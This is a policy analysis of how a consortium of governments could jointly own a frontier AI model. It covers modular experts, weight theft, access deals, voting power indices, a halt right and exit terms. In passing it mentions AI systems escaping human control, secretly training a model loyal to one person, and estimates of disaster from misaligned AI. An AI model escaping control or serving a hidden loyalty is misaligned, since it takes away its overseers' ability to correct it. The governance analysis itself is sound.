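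Removing a part does not recall copies that other members have kept. An expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 maths documents and tried to make them reproduce the rest. The maths expert on its own reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost word for word, the merged model 0.7 per cent, and a model not trained on the maths collection 0.1 per cent. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any one record.

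The other members may not even need a copy of the part that is withdrawn. To merge models of different designs, Feng and colleagues first used each contributed model's answers to about 12,000 questions to distil it into a standard 7-billion-weight model. They did this with permission, but a group that expected a member to leave could do the same in secret. O'Hare's method has a similar limit, because the other organisations have already seen a correction's values by the time its owner withdraws it.

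If the others cannot copy or replace a part, its owner may have more power than its votes suggest. Suppose D has trained the only good maths expert. Going by the FlexOlmo scores, its departure could cost the group most of its ability in maths, so D could threaten to leave unless it received more of the income or got its way on an unrelated decision. Feng and colleagues define a measure that could help estimate this power. A model's "compositional strength" is the average, over several methods of combination, of

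performance with all the models − performance without that model.

Calculations for sixteen models showed no consistent link between how much a system depended on a model and how well that model performed alone. Members therefore cannot tell from ordinary test scores who is indispensable, and should test the system without each part before they agree on terms.

The others could protect themselves by training a second maths expert, or by requiring anyone who leaves to give notice and grant a temporary licence first. Training a second expert is practical when similar data are available elsewhere, as they are for maths, but it may be impossible when D's data are the medical records of its own population. A temporary licence would prevent D from withdrawing its part at once.

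## The case against holding powerful AI jointly

Critics of joint control argue that a consortium would decide more slowly than a single owner and would give spies more people and buildings to target. They add that if a joint project replaced its rivals, it could hold more power than they ever had separately. They would rather leave AI to several national or private developers under regulation, and let countries without a frontier model negotiate for access.

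Some of the most careful criticism comes from people who have also worked on plans for joint projects. MacAskill lists both the advantages and drawbacks of an international project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western AGI development should merge into one project, which they expect would work closely with the US government. Their best guess is that merging is "probably net bad", though they call the question very unclear. Because they are writing about merging projects rather than sharing ownership, some of their objections apply only to a consortium without rivals.

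### Slow decisions

MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and could fall behind its competitors. He also worries that incompetence could let AI systems escape human control, so badly run committees would create safety risks as well as commercial ones.

Europe's record with joint computing projects is discouraging. According to Brookings, the EU announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise 20 billion euros for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. It opened the tender almost eighteen months later, with up to 10 billion euros of public money, and the first sites will probably not operate until mid-2028. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, spent years on standards and pilot projects but never produced a competitor to the big American providers.

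But Airbus succeeded, and it was also a cross-border project. Brookings attributes the difference to organisation. Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital, and nobody responsible for a product. Leicht would therefore run a joint laboratory like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" who would deal with the laboratory but stay out of its technical work.

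According to Forethought's overview, MacAskill's plan gives the United States a majority on ordinary questions partly to keep the project from getting bogged down. This would probably help, but the other members would lose most of their influence.

Slow decisions can also make a project safer or more dangerous, depending on what happens when the members disagree. A deadlock keeps a dangerous run going if training continues until the members vote to stop it, but prevents the run if every large run needs their approval. Requiring approval is safer, but a consortium with close competitors might not be able to accept the delays. Delay thus depends mostly on the consortium's design, although no voting rule can shorten the time governments need to negotiate the founding agreement.

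### More places to steal from

Every member that holds a copy of the weights is another target for theft, and one theft is enough to lose control of them, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 2 per cent for a single owner, 8 per cent for four members and 17 per cent for nine. Over five years, the chance for nine members is 60 per cent.

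Separate national projects have a similar problem, since each has its own models and security. Hadshar and Davidson point out that merging them would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and the merged project could probably get the best protection the government has. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and it might be so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. They think merging would do more to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have a stronger motive. A consortium spread over several countries would lose some of the security advantage of merging.

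A consortium can reduce the risk by giving no member a full copy. Under MacAskill's proposal, the nine founders would hold encrypted parts of the weights, and at least six would have to agree to decrypt them. If each part had the same 2 per cent chance of theft, the chance of losing six in one year would be less than one in 100 million. However, this calculation covers only stored weights. The data centres need usable weights to run the model, so a thief who broke into one might not need the parts.

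Splitting the weights also does not protect know-how. Leicht notes that researchers who change employers take techniques with them, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He wants a joint laboratory to hire most of its engineers from frontier companies for this reason, but its own staff could also leave and take its techniques with them. Companies have this problem too, but it may be worse in a consortium, where several governments have to agree on whom to trust.

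### One project or several rivals

Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. If the project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would be closer to the government than several companies would be, since there is only one president to work with. At worst, a small group could use the project to take power permanently.

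A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such safeguards would last. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly sells them only as long as its rules require it to, and the people in charge might change the rules once they had enough power.

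MacAskill, by contrast, wants a temporary monopoly because it would give developers time to pause. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but think regulation could achieve much of this. Rivalry also has benefits, since companies check one another's systems and compete to look responsible. A merger might not increase the lead over China either. If it brought American AGI forward by six months and alarmed China into doing the same, the lead would not change. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause.

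The disagreement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with ours) below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of a pause.

Another reply is that power may become concentrated anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. In that case, it would be better for several democracies to hold AGI jointly than for one to hold it alone. This is a good reply if a single winner is likely, but Hadshar and Davidson do not think one is inevitable. Even with high training costs, there could be room for more than one project. If training cost each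 project $100 billion and AGI earned $250 billion in total, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

The objection therefore applies fully to MAGIC and to Intelsat for AGI, which would forbid or tightly control frontier training elsewhere. It hardly applies to EFAI or to the consortium that the bridge-power blueprint recommends, because each would be a new competitor to the American and Chinese companies.

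### Regulating developers instead of owning them

Those who would keep several developers still want governments to regulate them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that governments could supervise how the leading company trains and uses its models, and require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The company might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Any attempt to train a much more capable system could require approval from a central body. These measures would limit the leader's advantage without merging the companies, although selling weights would also create more copies that could be stolen.

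Regulation is harder for countries that have no frontier developer to regulate. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of advanced models and common standards, possibly set by a new United Nations institution that would also help verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The United States and China have the most advanced developers. Even if they accepted the proposal, testing would make foreign models safer but would not guarantee anyone access to them. Finland's president and Germany's chancellor signed, and both countries later helped to found EFAI, so some governments evidently want both regulation and joint ownership.

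### Access agreements

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that countries other than the United States and China should buy frontier AI under long-term agreements. Their most ambitious projects, he writes, would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He thinks the worst mistake is to recognise that AI matters and then put too much faith in a national laboratory. Such a laboratory may take years to fail, and in the meantime the government will see no need to negotiate for imports.

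Ordinary subscriptions would not be enough, because the supplier can change the price or the model whenever it likes. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the developers. An agreement would guarantee certain capabilities to the state and set the conditions on which private firms could buy the rest. He matches the protections to the risk:

| Risk | Protection |
|---|---|
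| The supplier raises prices or withholds the full-strength model | Data centres and software that work with several suppliers' models |
| The supplier diverts scarce computing power to other uses | Providers in several countries, and some computing power at home |
| The supplier cuts off access | Secure data centres at home for national security uses, and a weaker allied model as a fallback |

For most countries, this would be far cheaper than sharing in a frontier project. It also avoids all three objections to joint control, since the buyers do not have to run anything together.

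The last risk, that the exporting country cuts off access, is the hardest to protect against. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin that country's credibility for a long time. But the prospect of losing credibility deters only officials who are thinking about foreign customers. In *The Moonshot*, he describes the Fable 5 suspension as a side effect of domestic policy, in which Washington barely considered its allies. A framework agreement with Anthropic would not have prevented the suspension, because the company had to obey its own government.

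The United States does want to sell its AI abroad. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, which offers buyers financing, help with using AI in public services, and a role for their own leading AI companies alongside American technology. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and Australia, also signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Its aims include protecting infrastructure and reducing dependence on single suppliers, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The program and the declaration are useful, but they fall well short of a promise that the models will stay available.

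### The argument among middle powers in 2026

ECFR thinks such dependence invites coercion. It argues that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation even from Britain. It therefore wants the EU to start a cost-sharing club that would bet on cheaper routes to the frontier, such as AI for robots. The club would begin with joint development because few middle powers are interested in regulating AI together.

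Leicht thinks the cheaper routes are unlikely to succeed, because a new approach would probably still need a great deal of computing power, and a company that already had it would be likely to find the approach first. This is a strong objection to a club that hopes to reach the general frontier cheaply, but a club that concentrated on robots might do better. Brookings sees an opportunity in robotics because American companies are less established there, but it also notes that China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

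Brookings puts more weight on being able to choose between suppliers. Under its "modular sovereignty", members would still share large training runs, data centres and testing, but they would control their own applications. They could also work with American or Chinese firms, provided they did not divert shared assets or endanger the group's security. Members would get access in return for contributing money, energy, data or a promise to buy. Promises to buy could matter more than subsidies. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services, and half of one per cent of that would equal all the public money offered for the gigafactories.

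Countries may become less free to choose between suppliers. The US State Department has said that trusted partners in Pax Silica cannot also take a substantial part in "initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, but a former Kazakh diplomat calls its position "very precarious".

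In *The Moonshot*, Leicht rejects partial measures as a route to independence. He argues that a second-rate model will not help if Washington restricts the best models and these prove decisive, and that importing is cheaper than building if Washington does not restrict them. He estimates that building their own frontier system would cost middle powers $500 billion over four years. This includes $275–300 billion for chips and data centres, about $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for keeping voters' support, for example through electricity subsidies. He expects no government to pay this, and prefers access deals that make America and its allies depend on each other.

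His argument leaves out the cases in between. A government might lose the best model for only a few weeks, or only for some uses, and a slightly weaker model could then keep its hospitals and cyber defences running. Leicht himself recommends such a fallback in *Import Imperatives*. The two essays are compatible if the fallback is cheap insurance, but together they give little support for a consortium spending tens of billions on a model it knows will be second-best.

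The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that before building anything, middle powers could pool their control over scarce parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access to frontier models. Leicht would use the same leverage, including Europe's chipmaking machines, to stop Washington from blocking chip sales to a joint project. He acknowledges that leverage used to protect the project cannot also secure access, so the coalition would have to choose. Brookings would not use this leverage as a threat at all, for fear of provoking the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

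Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also favours cooperation over independence, in small groups with complementary strengths. A small group may be easier to hold together, but the United States could still offer one member a better deal. Leicht gives the example of Britain leaving in return for data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls. This danger applies to any consortium that the United States opposes, whatever its voting rules. Leicht would have members commit most of their money and computing power in advance, with limits on taking them back. That would make leaving expensive, but it would also discourage governments that were unsure about joining.

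## How voting rules divide control

How quickly a consortium decides depends largely on its voting rules. Members can decide faster by requiring fewer votes, but they will then be outvoted more often. A government might accept losing a vote on next month's computing schedule but not one on publishing the weights, so a consortium probably needs different voting rules for different decisions.

### Being outvoted and failing to agree

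The standard economic account of this trade-off comes from *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group of *N* members. The rule sets how many members, *k*, must agree before the group can act.

The person expects two kinds of cost. External costs, *C*(*k*), are the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes. They fall as *k* rises and reach zero when everyone must agree. Decision costs, *D*(*k*), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with *k*, most steeply near unanimity. When everyone must agree, each member can hold out for a better deal because the others can't go around them. The best rule is the *k* that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

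As an invented example, suppose a group of nine has external costs of 10(9 − *k*) and decision costs of *k*<sup>2</sup>, where *k* is the number of members who must agree. The total is lowest, at 65, when five must agree, and rises to 66 at four or six. For a more dangerous type of decision, with external costs of 20(9 − *k*), the total is lowest when all nine must agree. The same group should therefore use different rules for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock recommend something close to unanimity for changes to property rights, which can severely harm a member, and lower thresholds for most ordinary public services. Their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that if decision costs were almost zero, a rational person would always want unanimity.

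The theory fits an AI consortium imperfectly. It assumes that the person choosing a voting rule does not know who will win future votes. But A, with 45 per cent of the votes, expects to win most decisions, and D, with 10 per cent, expects to lose many, so they will disagree about the rule. The theory also assumes that a member is safe as long as the group does nothing new, which is not true if a model already running has become dangerous.

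### A bargaining experiment

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) tested whether people bargain harder when everyone has to agree. They put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Each student proposed a split, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. Half of the students needed two votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. Each student played fifteen games with changing partners and was paid for one of them.

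In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of the gap is automatic, because three yes votes are harder to get than two. But individuals were also more demanding under unanimity. When offered about 30 per cent of the money, roughly the least that standard theory says a player should accept, 64 per cent of players voted no under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that players under majority rule feared getting nothing in the next proposal.

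In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one player nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30 per cent.

Delay cost less than exclusion. A failed first round cost the group £2, so its expected loss was about 26 pence under majority rule and 60 pence under unanimity. A player who got nothing lost an equal share worth £6.67. Anyone who expected to be excluded every time, as D might, should have preferred unanimity. But a few months' delay could cost an AI consortium much more than 10 per cent of the value of its model.

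The experiment was small, the students could not talk to one another, and the difference in passage rates was only just statistically significant. Later work mostly agrees with its results. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups and that unanimity caused more delay in groups of either size. Unanimity did not do more harm in larger groups, although Miller and Vanberg had expected it to. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), groups chose their own rules. They tended to choose less restrictive ones when agreement was expensive and being outvoted did little harm, as Buchanan and Tullock had predicted.

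### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures influence by counting how often a member's vote decides the outcome. List every combination of members that has enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without it. The member's power is then

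number of combinations to which it is critical ÷ the sum of these numbers for all members.

Members A, B, C and D have 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent of the votes. Under simple majority, eight combinations can pass a proposal: AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without its votes. A is critical to six combinations, while B, C and D are each critical to two, their pair with A and BCD. That makes 12 critical votes in total, so by this measure A has 50 per cent of the power and the others have 16.7 per cent each. D has as much power as B because either can give A a majority, and B, C and D can outvote A only if all three vote together.

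If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, only AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD can pass it. A is critical to all five, B to three, and C and D to one each, so their shares of power are now 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. A now has a veto, because the others have only 55 per cent of the votes between them, yet its share of power has not changed. A's power does rise, from 50 to 58 per cent, on the Shapley–Shubik index, which counts how often each member casts the deciding vote when members join in every possible order.

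The table gives the Banzhaf index for several thresholds. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal, which is a rough guide to how hard it is to reach agreement.

| Votes needed | A | B | C | D | Ways to pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 6 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
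| 75% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 85% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 2 |
| All votes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Raising the threshold does not always protect the smallest member. At 60 per cent, A needs either B or C, and D's votes never change the result. The same is true at 57.5 per cent, the threshold that Intelsat's 1964 formula would give these four members. D should therefore work out which combinations of members can reach the threshold before it agrees to a rule, because a few percentage points can decide whether it has any formal power.

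A's power also depends on how the other votes are divided. If six equal members shared the other 55 per cent, A would need only one of them for a majority, and the six could outvote A only if they all voted together. A would have 84 per cent of the power with the same 45 per cent of the votes. But if B, C and D always voted together, they would control every majority decision.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is usually unrealistic. If D depends on A for its defence, D may rarely vote against A. The index is still useful for judging a draft agreement, when nobody knows which members will vote together in ten years.

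### The American share in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan for Forethought ties votes to equity and gives the United States 52 per cent. He does not calculate voting power, so the numbers that follow are not his. On ordinary questions, the United States would have all the voting power, because it could pass any measure alone and no measure could pass without it.

Major decisions require two thirds of the vote. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach that threshold. The other eight founders hold 15% between them, so the United States could pass a decision if all eight supported it. If one of them refused, the United States would probably need votes from countries outside the founding group.

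However, if companies and individuals, whose shares carry no votes, own *x* of the 100 points of equity and only voting equity counts, the American share of the votes is

52 ÷ (100 − *x*).

This reaches two thirds when *x* is 22. If companies bought nearly all of the 23 points for sale to non-founders, the United States could make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty.

The United States might even start with that power. Before the first sale, only 77 points would exist, and its 52 would be 67.5 per cent of them. It is also unclear whether the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing would all carry votes, since some of those countries would not be members. The draft treaty promises non-members a share of the profits but mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. If none of these 10 points carried votes, the United States would reach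 two thirds once companies owned 12 points.

MacAskill may not intend any of this. His main text says that the United States gets 52 per cent of the votes, which would be true if the treaty fixed that percentage regardless of who bought the other shares. The draft treaty should state that the percentage is fixed.

Requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which the draft treaty does not do, would be a stronger safeguard. If the United States already had two thirds of the votes, it would have 100 per cent of the power without this condition. With the condition, it would also need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. The United States is critical to all 93 combinations that include at least five of the eight, and each of the others is critical to the 35 in which exactly four of the remaining seven agree. The American share of the power would therefore be 93 ÷ (93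 + 8 × 35), or about 25 per cent, and each of the others would have about 9 per cent.

The allies should therefore care more about the founders' condition than about a few extra percentage points of equity. But the United States might not accept that condition, because it would let any four allies block a major decision while together holding perhaps 7.5 per cent of the equity.

### The rules governments have chosen

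Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, studied organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. They identified 334 and found the original voting rules of 266, recording the rule that each organisation's highest body used for regular, substantive business. According to the summary in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 45 per cent used majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted voting.

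The choice of voting rule depended strongly on the organisation's purpose. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, dealing with international security raised the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, while being a bank or fund raised the probability of weighted voting by 76 points. Having a major power among the founders raised the probability of weighted voting by 8 points. For organisations with none of these features, the estimated probability of unanimity fell from about 50 per cent with five founders to 25 per cent with fifteen, and was close to zero with more than forty.

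A consortium for powerful AI would resemble both a security organisation and a fund. Its members would want a veto because the model could affect their defence, while the largest contributors would want votes in proportion to their money. Requiring unanimity on some questions could perhaps work in a small group, but probably not in MAGIC, which would be open to all states.

These findings show what governments agreed to, but not whether the rules worked well. Blake and Payton recorded only one rule for each organisation, although many organisations use several. They argue that voting rules matter even when members rarely vote. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, a consensus usually means that directors with enough votes to pass a proposal support it, so the others see little point in forcing a vote.

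Forethought found that organisations usually apply their strictest voting rules to money, security and changes to the founding agreement. This is plausible, though Forethought's note is rough and relies heavily on conversations with language models. The IMF requires 70 per cent of the votes for investment decisions and 85 per cent for changes to its agreement or to members' quotas. Only the United States has enough votes to block an 85 per cent decision alone. In ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has much more than 10 per cent, but the members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members and changes in how they share the cost.

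Some organisations count both votes and members. Three fifths of the members, holding four fifths of the votes, must agree to change the rules of the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. A similar condition would give C and D more power. If a proposal needed two thirds of the votes and three of the four members, A, B, C and D would have 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent of the power, instead of 50, 30, 10 and 10.

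Protecting smaller members can drive away a large one. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, divides seats among groups of countries and requires a majority in each group for important decisions. Forethought attributes the United States' absence from the Authority to the lack of weighted voting. Unanimity can also push members to act outside an organisation. During the 2011 Libyan war, France wanted to keep political control of the campaign outside NATO, where every member had to agree. Turkey wanted NATO in charge so that it could restrain France, and blocked the alliance's planning when France would not give way.

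Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find all the main voting systems unsatisfactory but suggest that quadratic voting could in theory do better. Members spend credits on votes, and the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes one credit and three take nine. D could save its credits for decisions about medical uses, for example, and let A win on subjects that matter less to D. Posner and Sykes accept that the idea may be too unusual for governments to adopt. An AI consortium could try it on minor decisions first, but the members would still have to agree on how many credits each received.

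### Voting on how to build the system

Voting on a finished model comes too late to influence much of what it does. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify points throughout development at which affected people could make collective decisions. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. Their suggestions are meant for the wider public, but many would also suit a consortium.

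| Stage | What members could decide | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Which tests the system must pass, and with what scores | Elect a small set of tests; take the median of the proposed scores |
| Choosing data | How much should come from each type of source, and what to exclude | Combine members' preferred proportions; let them reject types of data |
| Labelling data | What to do when annotators disagree | Take the most common label, or keep the spread of opinions |
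| Choosing a design | How to balance capability against energy use or ease of explanation | Vote among designs that can do the job |
| Alignment | Which principles the model should follow | Elect a set of principles |
| Deployment | Whether the model has passed the agreed tests | An explicit collective decision |
| Operation | Which information sources and principles guide its answers | Settle general rules in advance |

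The median is useful because members gain little by exaggerating. Suppose A would accept a model that fails a safety test 5 per cent of the time, while B would accept 2 per cent, C 1 per cent and D 0.1 per cent. When votes are counted from the strictest proposal to the loosest, D and C together have 30 per cent and B brings the total to 55 per cent, past the halfway point, so the limit is 2 per cent. If A had demanded 50 per cent instead of 5, the limit would still be 2 per cent, whereas an average would have risen sharply.

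The method for choosing principles is meant to represent minorities. If the members elected ten principles by separate majority votes, A and one ally could choose all ten. Under a proportional method, B, C and D could together expect to choose about half. The principles might still conflict, and somebody would have to decide which takes priority.

Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework that they have not tested on a real system. They leave open who should take part and how much weight each person's preferences should have, and suggest that the weights might differ between stages. Varying the weights could help a consortium. Votes in proportion to money contributed make sense for choosing a computer supplier, but a country whose hospitals will use the model may deserve more say over the model's medical tests. The framework largely leaves out monitoring after deployment, so it offers little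 guidance on when to stop a model.

### Running, modifying and releasing

Buchanan and Tullock's theory suggests setting each threshold according to how much harm the act could do and how much it would cost to fail to agree. For AI, members should also ask whether they could undo the act. The four members might adopt rules like these:

| Act | Approval needed | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
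| Running the model for agreed purposes | None, within each member's allowance | Any member |
| Routine retraining | More than half of the votes | A with any other member, or B, C and D |
| A new kind of use, or removing a safeguard | Two thirds of the votes and three members | A with any two others |
| Releasing the weights | All members | All four together |
| Halting the model for three days | One member | Any member |
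| Extending the halt by a month | More than a third of the votes, from at least two members | A with any other member, or B with C or D |

Members should not need a vote for everyday use, but their use should be limited. Buchanan and Tullock describe a town that pays for road repairs from a common tax and lets any resident order them. Each resident gets the full benefit of a repaired street but pays only a small part of the cost, so the town repairs too many streets. If the consortium splits the electricity bill by voting share, D pays only 10 per cent of the cost of its own requests and has the same incentive to overuse the model. A fixed allowance or a charge for each hour of computing would solve this more easily than a committee could.

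New kinds of use are riskier. If B's intelligence service uses the model to search for flaws in foreign software, the other members may suffer retaliation even though they gain nothing. This sort of risk to other members justifies requiring a supermajority to approve new kinds of use.

Modifications vary more than any other act. Members can reverse routine retraining if they keep the previous version, so a simple majority should be enough. Removing a safeguard, or changing whose instructions the model follows, could do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Adding a safeguard should usually be easier than removing one, but the rules would have to prevent members from disguising a restriction on one partner as a safety measure. Otherwise, a majority might forbid the uses that D joined for.

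Releasing the weights should require the highest voting threshold because nobody can recall them. MacAskill applies the same two-thirds rule to release and deployment, but members can withdraw a deployed model if they host it themselves. Requiring unanimity would let D demand payment for consenting to a release, but this is tolerable because the members can keep using the model while they argue. If they founded the consortium mainly to publish open models, they should write the conditions for release into the founding agreement so that D cannot bargain over each release.

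### The right of one member to halt the model

The case for letting one member halt the model is that a short interruption usually does much less harm than a disaster, and that someone is more likely to act in time. Suppose the model has started to do something dangerous, and each of four members independently has an even chance of recognising it. If any one of them can halt the model, the chance that somebody does is 94 per cent. If three of the four have to agree, it is 31 per cent. In reality the members would share some evidence and blind spots, so the gap would probably be smaller.

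Allowing any member to halt the model alone also leads to more false alarms. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, a consortium of four would halt the model unnecessarily about once every two years, and a consortium of nine about once a year. A consortium could tolerate this if each halt lasted three days, but not if each lasted six months while a competitor caught up.

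Deliberate abuse is the greater danger. D could stop the model the week before A needs it for a military operation, or threaten to do so unless A makes concessions on fishing rights. A member with a stake in a rival company could halt a training run to help that company. An earlier experiment by Kagel and colleagues, which Miller and Vanberg describe, gave one player in each group of three a veto over how to divide money. The players with a veto got larger shares, and their groups took longer to agree. A right to stop the whole system could be a much stronger bargaining tool than a veto over a single proposal.

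If each founder in MacAskill's plan could use its kill switch alone, New Zealand could stop a project in which it might own less than 2 per cent. Bostrom's example of a shared switch, which requires six out of nine countries, prevents blackmail by one country but might be too slow in an emergency.

As a compromise, any member could halt the model for up to three days if it gave the others its reasons, but a longer halt would need more support. A member should not be able to halt the model twice for the same reason, or it could get around the time limit by repeating short halts. The consortium could also charge a member for the lost computing time if independent reviewers found that it had acted in bad faith. It should not charge for honest mistakes, because charging for them would make members hesitate when they saw real danger.

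The rules for restarting the model matter as much as those for stopping it. If restarting required two thirds of the votes, D could halt the model and, with B's support, keep it off indefinitely, because A and C have only 65 per cent. The halt should therefore end automatically unless enough members vote to extend it. During a month-long extension, reviewers could examine the model and the members could agree on repairs. Hospitals and other essential services could use an older version in the meantime, if the members had kept one running and the fault did not affect it.

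## What happens when a member leaves

A member that keeps losing votes, or can no longer pay its share, may want to leave the consortium. In an ordinary joint venture, it would withdraw its money and leave. But a member of an AI consortium may already have a copy of the model's weights, or may have built its hospitals' software around the model, which it will no longer help govern. The members therefore need to agree on exit terms before any of them wants to leave.

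A member may leave a consortium voluntarily, or the others may expel it for breaking the rules or failing to pay. The members may also dissolve the consortium together and divide what it owns. Under older American partnership law, one partner's departure dissolved the firm, and the partners had to sell its assets unless they agreed to carry on. Newer statutes more often let the remaining partners buy out the one who leaves and continue the business. A consortium should write the newer rule into its agreement, because otherwise a member with 10 per cent of the votes might be able to end the project by resigning.

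A member should receive the same payment whether it resigns or is expelled. If expulsion paid less, the majority could save money by expelling a partner that was about to resign. If it paid more, a member that wanted to leave might break a rule on purpose to get expelled.

### What a leaver might claim

| Claim | What it would give D | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of the model's value, or of what D paid in | Members will disagree about what the model is worth |
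| Continued use | An account with the host | The host can close the account later |
| A copy of the weights | Independence from the others | Nobody can recall the copy |
| Its data | Its records back, and an end to their effect on the model | Removing the effect is practical only if D trained a separate part |
| Its staff | The engineers it lent to the project | They take the project's know-how with them |

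These claims overlap, because if the others paid D a tenth of the model's value and also gave D a copy, they would be paying for something D still had.

D's claim to a copy of the weights is the hardest to settle because granting it would create a fork, a second version of the model that the consortium does not control. On the day D left, its copy would be as good as the one the others kept. As a member, D needed two thirds of the votes and two partners to remove a safeguard, and everyone's consent to release the weights. After leaving, D, the smallest member, could do both alone, which the rules had not allowed even A to do, and the others could not halt its copy.

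But refusing D a copy may trap it in the consortium. Suppose D has paid $100 million, supplied patient records and connected its hospitals to the model, and would have to spend $300 million to replace the system. The other members could raise D's charges or neglect the medical work, and D would still be better off staying until this treatment cost it about $300 million.

The members could compromise by giving D hosted access to the current version for two years, at the price members pay. This would avoid a fork and give D time to find a replacement. It would not help much if D was leaving because it distrusted the host state, but the members could then run D's version in a data centre in another country.

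### How one exit changes everyone else's control

If D leaves and its 10 per cent of the votes is divided among the other members in proportion to their shares, A has 50 per cent, B has 27.8 and C has 22.2. B, C and D could previously outvote A with 55 per cent. B and C now have only half the votes, so they can no longer pass anything that A opposes. If A also chairs the meetings and the chair breaks ties, A can decide ordinary business alone.

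The table shows each member's share of voting power, on the Banzhaf index, before and after D leaves.

| Votes needed | Before (A, B, C, D) | After (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Two thirds | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 75% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

Under the two-thirds rule, C gains power and B loses it, because C can now pass a decision with A alone. At 75 per cent, C has no power, because A and B can reach the threshold without it, while A and C cannot reach it without B. The departure also changes the effect of rules that count members. If removing a safeguard requires the agreement of three members, all the remaining members must now agree.

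The members could avoid much of this by choosing who takes over D's share. If B and C bought half each, A, B and C would hold 45, 30 and 25 per cent of the votes, and B and C could still outvote A. The founding agreement could give the smaller members the first chance to buy, but they might not have the money, and they would also have to pay D's tenth of the bills.

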